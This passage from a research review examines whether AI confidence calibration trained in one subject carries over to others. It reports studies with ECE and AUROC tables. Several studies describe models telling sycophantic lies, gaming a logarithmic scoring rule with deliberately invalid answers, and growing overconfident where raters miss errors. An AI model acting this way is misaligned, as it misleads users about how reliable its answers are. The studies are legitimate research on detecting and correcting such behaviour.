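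The researchers also compared seven ways of adapting the model, including several that worked directly with its internal activations. The best method scored at or barely above chance on 6 of the 15 hardest tests. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters using examples, was most accurate when training and test data came from the same source (94%), but it generalised less well than the best method.

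These reward models are old, but they illustrate a problem that applies to any study of transfer. If a reward model trained on arithmetic also prefers good tax answers, it may have learned to reward accuracy, or it may prefer the fluent writing that usually accompanies accuracy. Ordinary tax questions would not distinguish these explanations, but a choice between a fluent wrong answer and an awkward right one would.

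### When reward models transfer

More recent studies find that how well transfer works depends on what changes between training and testing. *Divergent Paths* (2026) examines a reward model for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The reward model learned to separate successful attempts from failed ones. On attempts by a language model absent from its training data, its AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.835 when the data covered two other models instead of one, close to its AUROC of about 0.86 on familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, however, it did no better than an untrained version, and training on more benchmarks did not help.

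Reward models can also fail to transfer between datasets of the same broad kind. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a smaller teacher model, much as a capable model might learn from fallible raters. They trained each reward model on a single helpfulness or harmlessness dataset, then tested it on others in the same category. One of the larger models beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on its own dataset but by only 0.52 points on another.

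Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels had fitted the larger model's internal features to quirks of one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original features. In one case, the penalty raised the larger model's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. In another, even with the penalty, the larger model was 0.33 points ahead of its teacher on its own dataset but 2.61 points behind on an unfamiliar one.

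Training on several domains at once may not solve the problem. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes interference between domains in reward models that write out their judgements. A model trained jointly in three specialist domains was 58.1% accurate on ordinary chat, which was not one of the three, compared with 59.4% for the untrained version. Training a specialist for each domain and then combining their skills in one model gave 61.0%. The differences are small, but they show that the effect of adding domains can depend on how a developer combines them.

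Reward models may also apply a general preference when a prompt requires a specific one. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts whose details made only one response suitable. The best of 24 reward models picked that response 49.27% of the time.

These studies suggest that preferences about style transfer between subjects more easily than judgements of quality. Training could therefore consistently push a language model towards confident wording in every subject, but give it a reliable signal about correctness only in subjects that the raters covered.

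### What truth has in common across subjects

The language model may share information between subjects even if the reward model does not. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for such information by training probes on a model's activations. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The true statements included "a triangle has three sides" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".

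A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four. This is some evidence for a general disposition, since the model's information about truth in logic and in fiction at least overlaps.

The same probes almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding the opinion of a user who claimed expertise. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The probes also failed when the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on data from this instruction had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

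One probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. The earlier failures therefore showed only that training on one kind of data had not found the common direction. After removing the common directions, Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. They conclude that a model contains truth directions ranging from general to specific.

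They could predict very accurately how well a probe would transfer. For two probes with weights a and b, they calculated

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ describes how the activations vary together in the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. But the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes that score the same statements alike will naturally perform alike. The calculation also needs a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, so a developer could not use it to forecast transfer to a subject that nobody has checked.

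Later training can change what a model shares between domains. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which were trained only to predict text, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar decline, but only with one setting of the probe. Something in chat training apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, but the comparison does not separate the effect of ratings from that of other training.

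### Confidence within and between domains

A probe for true statements does not measure how sure a model is of its own answer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) studied this confidence in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using nine datasets of factual recall, logic and mathematics. Probes trained to predict whether the model's answer was right were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. Before the model answered, the best probes had an expected calibration error (ECE) about 0.18 lower in factual recall and 0.20 lower in logic, but only 0.01 lower in mathematics.

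Kale then trained a second kind of predictor, which used the model's activations before it answered to estimate what a probe would output afterwards, when more information was available. With 500 training examples, this predictor had an average ECE of about 0.27 on unfamiliar datasets from the same domain, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary probe.

The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.56 and 0.63 for transfer between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. More training examples did not steadily reduce it, and the new predictor did not reliably beat the ordinary probe. Kale concludes that information about confidence carries over between similar datasets but does not form a universal measure.

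Kale selected the questions so that right and wrong answers each made up at most 65% of a dataset. A predictor that always gave a probability of 50% would therefore have an ECE of at most 0.15, though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Even the successful transfers within a domain were worse calibrated than that. An ECE near 0.6 between domains means that the predictors must often have given extreme probabilities that were badly wrong.

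Such errors could arise even if some useful information carried over. A probe's scores can shift up or down in a new domain but keep their ranking, as happened in the collapsed models that Bottman and Oblomkov examined. Kale reports only the ECE for transfer between domains, and AUROC would be needed to distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of information. Kale also trained these predictors on one domain at a time. Ying and colleagues' reasoning suggests that training on all three domains together might find a common direction that separate training missed.

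Expressions of doubt can also change meaning between subjects. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) estimated a model's internal confidence from the consistency of its repeated answers. The same hedging phrase corresponded to substantially different levels of confidence in different datasets, often in line with task difficulty. If a model learned from arithmetic ratings to say "probably" more often, a user could not assume that the word indicated the same confidence in an answer about tax.

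### Does behaviour use a shared direction?

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model does not use when it answers. To test whether Llama-8B uses truth directions, Ying and colleagues added them to its activations as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured how this changed the odds of the right answer against a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

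Directions specific to one domain raised these odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The interventions therefore changed how strongly the model favoured an answer but did not reliably correct its mistakes.

The test may have favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from factual datasets and all the questions were factual. The general direction also contained information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

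Suppose a model has one feature that is active only for doubtful arithmetic and another that is active only for doubtful tax answers. A probe that adds the two would detect doubt in both subjects, and a researcher might take its direction to represent doubt in general. But if ratings taught the model to hedge whenever the arithmetic feature was active, its tax answers would stay the same. A more direct test than probing would be to train a model to hedge in arithmetic, find the internal change responsible, and undo it to see whether any new hedges in tax law also disappear.

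A bad habit could spread between domains even if they shared no truth direction. A model can end every answer with "Confidence: 10" without using any information about whether the answer is right. It can also be cautious about every answer without that information, which may be why abstention spread so quickly from hard trivia questions to easy ones in the experiment by Che and colleagues. To become well calibrated in tax law, by contrast, a model needs some internal sign of which tax answers are doubtful, and training has to connect that sign to what the model tells the user.

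## Whether calibration trained in one domain carries to others

Several research groups have trained a model to give accurate confidence estimates on one kind of question and then tested it on others. Their results are the closest available evidence on whether training a model not to overstate its confidence about arithmetic would also reduce its overconfidence about tax law.

### A reward for accurate confidence

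In ordinary RLVR, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever confidence the model expresses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from that reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what it might have got wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

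y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q = p, so accurate confidence maximizes the reward. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60%, but only 0.20 when it states 100%.

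Training must also reward correct answers, because a model can otherwise avoid a Brier penalty by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone across the whole response, accuracy fell to zero and calibration was perfect.

Even with a reward for right answers, some proper scoring rules can give a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence a higher average score than a real attempt. The logarithmic score does this when the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right, because its penalties have no upper limit. In an artificial prediction task, a model trained with this score gave an invalid answer almost every time. The same reward did not have this effect on ordinary questions.

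### Results on HotpotQA and six other tests

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs that the model must find among irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In a separate run, they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

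On HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.03, while ordinary RLVR lowered it to 0.37. Averaged over six other tests, the ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR. The two methods had similar accuracy. RLCR scored 62% on HotpotQA and RLVR 63%, and on the other tests they averaged 56% and 54%.

The ranking of answers got worse outside the training domain. AUROC was 0.80 on new questions of the kind used in training, some with paragraphs missing, compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests. The similarity of the last two scores therefore doesn't show that the ranking carried over intact. Part of the drop from 0.80 may be because a missing paragraph is an easy sign of doubt to learn.

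The table shows results for each test before training and after each run. Parentheses mark tests in the same domain as the training. The accuracy figures are for the model trained on HotpotQA.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, HotpotQA run | ECE, maths run | AUROC before | AUROC, HotpotQA run | AUROC, maths run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
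| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | (0.12) | 0.59 | 0.72 | (0.67) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | (0.12) | 0.52 | 0.74 | (0.63) |
| HotpotQA | 62% | 0.53 | (0.03) | 0.18 | 0.54 | (0.69) | 0.61 |

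Before training, the model appears to have stated roughly 90% confidence about everything, since its accuracy and ECE added up to between 0.89 and 0.96 on every test. It happened to be right 89% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so it looked perfectly calibrated there.

Training on HotpotQA lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on five of the six other tests but raised it to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. The trained model answered 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA the model was still far too confident. If nearly all the error was overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points.

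The fall in average ECE from 0.40 to 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks. The model was right on 44% of new questions of the kind it had trained on. If it had stated 44% confidence for every question in the six other tests, its average ECE would have been 0.24. For the mathematics run, a constant 69% would have given 0.26, and the model achieved 0.25. Much of the improvement in ECE could therefore have come from the model no longer claiming to be nearly certain, without any judgement about which subjects were hard.

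The AUROC figures are better evidence that something useful carried over, because giving every question the same confidence would score only 0.50. But the benefit was too small to make up for the errors in the overall level of confidence. Someone who knew the model's accuracy on each of the six tests, and stated it for every question in that test, would have an average Brier score of 0.17, which is lower (better) than the model's 0.21. In the training domain, the model did better than this strategy, scoring 0.19 against 0.25.

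### Why some of the training carried over

Damani and colleagues suggest three explanations. The model may benefit from reasoning about its own uncertainty, it may become more adaptable because its accuracy keeps changing during training, or it may use the same internal features to answer a question and to judge the answer.

Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's average ECE on the other tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward mattered more than the prompt.

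A comparison with a separate judge offers some support for the shared-features explanation. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. On questions like those used in training, its AUROC was 0.77, close to RLCR's 0.80. On the six other tests, it fell to 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. But the two methods judged different sets of answers, which could also explain the difference.

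The main result also held for other models trained on HotpotQA. For OLMo-2-7B, average ECE on the other tests fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on the other tests than on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.23.

### Training on mathematics

The run trained on mathematics is closer to the case of arithmetic and tax law. RLCR reduced the average ECE from 0.39 to 0.10 on three mathematics tests and from 0.45 to 0.25 on five others. Outside mathematics, ranking improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.53 to 0.60. Ranking was barely better than chance on obscure facts and did not improve on common sense.

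In a variant of this run, the model first studied 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model. This raised AUROC outside mathematics to 0.66, but accuracy there fell to 44%, from 51% with plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often worked out the right answer, then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. The habit of answering with a number had spread to subjects where it made no sense. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this brought accuracy back up to 50%, but AUROC fell to 0.62.

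In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used RLCR and several alternatives to train two other models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics, then tested them on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. In their own method, the model states its confidence twice, once before reasoning and again after answering. It receives more reward the closer the first figure is to its success rate over several attempts at the question, and the closer the second is to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The results below use the second figure.

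CALIBER was better calibrated than RLCR on all three new tests for both models, but very hard questions remained a problem. Both models answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The smaller model's ECE on this test fell from 0.72 to 0.30, which suggests that its average confidence fell from about 77% to 35%. That is a large improvement for a model trained only on mathematics, where it was right 78% of the time, but the model was still far too confident.

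Good calibration in the training domain did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, so that the figure stated after answering had to match the success rate over several attempts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this barely changed the ECE in mathematics (0.024 swapped, 0.028 unswapped), but on SimpleQA the ECE was 0.53 with the targets swapped and 0.30 without. A developer who tested only mathematics would have slightly preferred the swapped version, despite its worse calibration on SimpleQA.

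Another of their comparisons shows how a model can score well on calibration in one domain by always stating the same confidence. A 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 in mathematics, nearly the best of any method. Its AUROC was 0.51, so it was probably stating much the same confidence for every problem. Its average ECE on the three other tests was 0.38.

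### A separate predictor of confidence

A separate model can learn to judge a language model's answers. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems with ordinary RLVR. They saved its internal activations and used them to train a small neural network, CoCal, to predict whether each answer was right. They then tested CoCal on five sets of mathematics problems and five of factual questions.

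CoCal had an ECE of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.104 on the factual questions, while the ECE of RLCR, which Ni and colleagues trained for comparison, rose from 0.105 to 0.354. Both methods were worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on the factual questions than in mathematics. AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.726 for a version of CoCal with a slightly different training target, and from 0.857 to 0.666 for RLCR.

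This is much better than Kale's result for transfer between domains, where predictors that read activations had an ECE of about 0.6. The choice of training answers seems to matter. Ni and colleagues trained an identical network on answers to the same questions, but took all the answers from the finished model instead of collecting them throughout its training. This network's ECE was only slightly worse in mathematics, at 0.120, but rose to 0.176 on factual questions. Answers collected during training include mistakes that the finished model no longer makes, so they may expose the network to a wider range of failures. This fits Damani and colleagues' suggestion that what a model learns is more adaptable when its accuracy changes.

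CoCal leaves the language model's own words unchanged, so it does not make the model more honest. A developer would have to show the predictor's figure to users or use it to change the answer.

### Medical questions

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, studied transfer in both directions between HotpotQA and medical case reports, from which the model has to name a diagnosis. Qwen3-4B listed several possible answers and gave each a probability, including one for "none of the above". The probabilities had to add up to 1, and the one for the leading answer served as the model's confidence. They then trained the model with the RLCR reward.

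Training on HotpotQA lowered the ECE on medical cases from 0.34 to 0.16, more than three-quarters of the improvement from training on medical cases directly. Training on medical cases lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.32 to 0.24, about a quarter of the improvement from direct training. The second transfer was a weak success, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a failure. They suggest that the two tasks differ in how complex the reasoning is.

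Another possible reason is that the medical cases taught the model little about which answers to doubt. Even direct training on them raised AUROC only from 0.65 to 0.66, while direct training on HotpotQA raised it from 0.71 to 0.85. HotpotQA training did not improve the ranking of diagnoses either, so the improvement on medical cases was entirely in the level of confidence.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on multiple-choice medical exam questions and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. Averaged over all subjects, ECE fell from 0.09 to 0.05 and AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.80. The table shows the Brier score for some of the subjects.

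| Subject | Before medical training | After medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.211 | 0.190 |
| History | 0.271 | 0.231 |
| Law | 0.322 | 0.297 |
| Business | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| Mathematics | 0.066 | 0.067 |

The model improved more on history than on health, although its training was medical. It improved a little on law, but law remained its worst subject, with a Brier score above the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

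Calibration carried over less well to harder questions than to new subjects. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical exam on which the model was right about 20% of the time, the ECE fell only from 0.47 to 0.45. For a user, an easy question in an unfamiliar subject may therefore be safer than a hard question in the subject the developers checked.

The form of the confidence statement also mattered. When the model gave a single figure instead of a list of probabilities, the same medical training lowered its ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.24 to 0.17, but AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The model became less overconfident, but its confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

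### Does ranking carry over better than the level of confidence?

The table compares the runs that trained a model to state its own confidence. Each cell shows the figures before and after training. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the same-domain figures come from questions like those in the training data, some with paragraphs missing. CALIBER is the method with two confidence figures, and "list" means the model gave a probability for each possible answer.

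| Training data | Model and method | ECE, same domain | ECE, other domains | AUROC, same domain | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 0.59 → 0.08 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Mathematics | Command R7B, RLCR | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
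| Mathematics | Command R7B, CALIBER | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.47 → 0.16 | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Mathematics | North Mini Code (30B), RLCR | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.48 → 0.24 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Mathematics | North Mini Code (30B), CALIBER | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 0.51 → 0.11 | 0.64 → 0.35 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.58 → 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, list | 0.32 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.16 | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
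| Medical cases | Qwen3-4B, list | 0.34 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

In every run, calibration improved outside the training domain but remained worse there than within it. Ranking usually improved too. In the first seven rows, the AUROC gain in other domains was between about a quarter and four-fifths of the gain in the training domain. In the two runs with medical cases, AUROC in other domains hardly changed.

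The gains in ECE are harder to interpret, because a badly overconfident model can improve a lot just by lowering its confidence on every answer. In Ni and colleagues' results for RLCR, for example, the model's average confidence was 60% in mathematics, where it was right 54% of the time, and 62% on factual questions, where it was right 31% of the time. It had learned a sensible level of confidence for mathematics and applied it to much harder questions. It could still rank its factual answers better than before training.

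That result and the per-test figures for HotpotQA suggest that a model's ranking of its answers by confidence often carries over to a new domain better than its overall level of confidence does. But CoCal's level held steady while its ranking got worse, and HotpotQA training improved, on medical cases, only the level. Under CALIBER, the 30-billion-parameter model kept more of its gain in ranking than the 7-billion-parameter one, but the two have different designs, so size may not be the reason.

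If only the ranking carries over, the freelancer with a tax question could sensibly check the answers with the lowest stated confidence first, but she couldn't assume that nine in ten of the answers marked "90% sure" are right.

Finlay and colleagues chose the best stage of each training run using the same mathematics questions on which they reported results, which may make the figures for the training domain look slightly better than they should. All the averages depend on which tests the researchers picked. SimpleQA alone accounts for more than half of the remaining error in CALIBER's averages for both models.

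### Corrections fitted after training

A developer can also leave a model alone and correct its confidence afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence μ. They then fitted a correction with two adjustable numbers, w and b:

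μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b),

where the logit turns a probability into log-odds and σ turns the result back into a probability. A language model rewrote each answer with a hedging phrase that matched the corrected figure, and three other models judged how confident the new wording sounded.

The table gives the average reduction in ECE for five models, measured from the wording of their answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

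| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction helped on every test, and the correction learned from TruthfulQA helped more on MMLU than the one learned from MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a domain with only a slight bias gives the method little to learn from. The method learns a stronger correction from a domain with a stronger bias, and that correction also helps in another domain if the bias there runs in the same direction.

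As long as w is positive, this kind of correction keeps the confidence figures in the same order, so any improvement comes from changing their level. The correction can therefore carry over quite well between domains that share a bias, but it can do harm when the domains have different biases. The model in the earlier example always stated 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time in one domain and 81% in the other. A correction fitted in the second domain would change 90% to 81%, which would double the model's underconfidence in the first domain from 9 points to 18. Something similar seems to have happened to the RLCR model on CommonsenseQA.

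Fitting a correction to many domains at once may reduce this risk. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) did this for AI agents that use tools over many steps. The method summarises the record of each attempt in 48 numbers, such as the number of steps and how the model's word probabilities shift from one step to the next. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the chance that the attempt succeeded. None of the numbers depends directly on the subject of the task, which may help them carry over to other domains.

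Zhang and colleagues trained a general version on several datasets and applied it to GAIA, a set of difficult tasks that require planning and tools. The general version had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, but a low ECE does not show that a method can pick out the failures. On one very hard exam, a version fitted to that exam alone had an ECE of 0.03 but an AUROC of 0.64.

### Calibration training in people

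People also seem to carry over to other tasks only part of what they learn about their own confidence. In 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people repeated practice at judging probabilities, with detailed feedback after each session. Most of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

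Calibration also differs between professions that get different feedback. In studies from the 1970s and early 1980s, American weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain, while physicians greatly overestimated the chance that patients had pneumonia. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a physician may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Feedback probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a physician who fears missing a serious illness has a reason to overestimate its probability.

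### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how carefully raters checked each domain, and no other published experiment appears to have. The researchers mostly tried to keep mistakes out of the verdicts. Damani and colleagues, for instance, used only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker can make training unstable.

These experiments also differ from the case of arithmetic and tax law because their training left out the other domains. A developer who uses careless raters for tax law does train on tax answers, and raters who miss errors reward the model for sounding sure. Calibration learned from arithmetic would have to overcome that effect, so transfer may be weaker in practice than in these studies.

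Overconfidence can spread between domains as well. After ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, the average ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on the six other tests rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLVR on mathematics raised average ECE on three other tests from 0.47 to 0.57 for the smaller model and from 0.48 to 0.59 for the larger one. Although RLVR did not reward the models for stating high confidence, they became more overconfident in subjects outside the training data.

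The two RLCR runs happened to use different checkers, which allows a rough comparison. On HotpotQA, a program accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly, so it probably rejected some right answers with different wording. A model trained on such verdicts should learn to understate its confidence, which might explain why the HotpotQA model was underconfident on CommonsenseQA. But the mathematics run had a nearly perfect checker and led to an even higher ECE on CommonsenseQA (0.34 compared with 0.30), so the checker was probably not the main cause of the miscalibration.

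Researchers could test directly whether calibration carries over by using the RLCR reward to train three models on arithmetic and tax questions whose right answers they know. The first model would train on both subjects, with correct verdicts in arithmetic but 70% of the wrong answers in tax law marked as right. The second would train only on the tax questions, with the same faulty verdicts, and the third only on the arithmetic. The researchers would then measure all three models' confidence against the true answers.

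If the first model was less overconfident about tax law than the second, careful checking in arithmetic would have improved its calibration in tax law. If it was more overconfident about arithmetic than the third, careless checking in tax law would have worsened its calibration in arithmetic. The first model's results would also show whether it had learned a separate rule for each subject or one rule for both.

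Randomly marking wrong answers as right would imitate raters whose attention lapses. To imitate raters who lack expertise, the researchers could instead accept every answer that makes a particular mistake, such as applying a deduction to the wrong kind of taxpayer. The model could then learn to be confident about those answers, and practice in arithmetic might do little to prevent this.

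## Calibration and overclaiming across domains in current models

If uneven checking shapes calibration, released models should be more overconfident in subjects where raters miss more errors. Outsiders can measure a model's calibration in each subject, but they rarely know how carefully raters checked answers in it. They have to rely on rough substitutes, such as whether a program could check the answers, and subjects that differ in that way usually differ in others too.

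### Calibration by subject

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 7,870 multiple-choice questions from nine subjects of MMLU-Pro. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer and the median stated confidence, and repeated the test with five wordings of the prompt. The model dates from July 2024, so the pattern across subjects is more informative than the absolute levels.

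The table averages their results over the five wordings. The average confidence is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which assumes that the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Subject | Wrong answers | Average confidence | ECE | ECE divided by share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 61% | 85% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Engineering | 59% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| History | 43% | 91% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
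| Physics | 37% | 92% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Computer science | 32% | 93% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 27% | 94% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Psychology | 26% | 92% | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Economics | 25% | 86% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Biology | 19% | 94% | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Law and engineering had by far the largest calibration errors, but they were also the hardest subjects. The model's confidence changed little across subjects, while its accuracy ranged from 39% to 81%. In law, for example, its confidence was 9 percentage points lower than in mathematics, but its accuracy was 34 points lower. As a result, its calibration error rose closely with its share of wrong answers (a correlation of 0.98).

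The earlier calculation about missed errors lets us adjust for difficulty. A model that learns to predict raters' approval states a confidence of 1 − (1 − p)c, which is too high by (1 − p)(1 − c). It is therefore more overconfident in hard subjects even if raters are equally careful in every subject. Dividing this excess by the share of wrong answers, 1 − p, gives 1 − c, the share of errors that raters miss. If raters had missed more errors in law than in mathematics, the last column should be higher for law, but it is slightly lower.

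The model was right about three-quarters of the time in each of mathematics, psychology and economics, so its calibration in these subjects can also be compared without the formula. Mathematics had the largest calibration error of the three, even though programs can check it more easily than the other two.

Both comparisons are rough because the formula assumes that raters accept every right answer, and the model's raters may never have seen exam questions like these. Difficulty could explain the poor figure for law without uneven checking, but the results don't show that raters checked law carefully.

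### Other kinds of question and context

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models and compared four types of question rather than subjects. Its 200 multiple-choice questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model was asked every question three times.

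Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics, as we would expect from uneven checking. But a model that is usually right can be well calibrated just by stating high confidence, so this result has the same problem as the one for law.

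The unknowable questions are a better test of whether models bluff wherever raters cannot check, because an ordinary rater could not have answered them either. Such bluffing should have made the models overconfident on these questions, but they tended to state 25% confidence and guessed right considerably more often than that. Even Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and book wording, was slightly underconfident here.

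This is evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, though the test made doubt easy to express. The models had to give a number on a scale where 25 meant a random guess. The questions were also obviously unanswerable from memory, whereas a plausible question about tax law has no such sign that the model may not know the answer.

The subject can also affect how models put probabilities into words, even when difficulty stays the same. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose a phrase such as "unlikely" or "virtually certain". They presented the same sets in six contexts, including cancer, floods, gambling and restaurant recommendations. Most of the models were small, but they included GPT-5.4.

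Context alone could change how well the order of a model's phrases matched the order of the probabilities. When the models received summary statistics instead of raw predictions, context mattered less, but the models were still miscalibrated. The test measured how models describe someone else's predictions, not how confident they are in their own answers. Still, it suggests that a model could be better calibrated on one subject than another because of how it talks about them, even if it judged both equally well.

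Results for how well models rank their answers by confidence look different from results for their level of confidence. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models on general questions, a broad academic exam and a medical entrance exam. In their simplest method, a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is right. They use the probability it assigns to "right" as its confidence.

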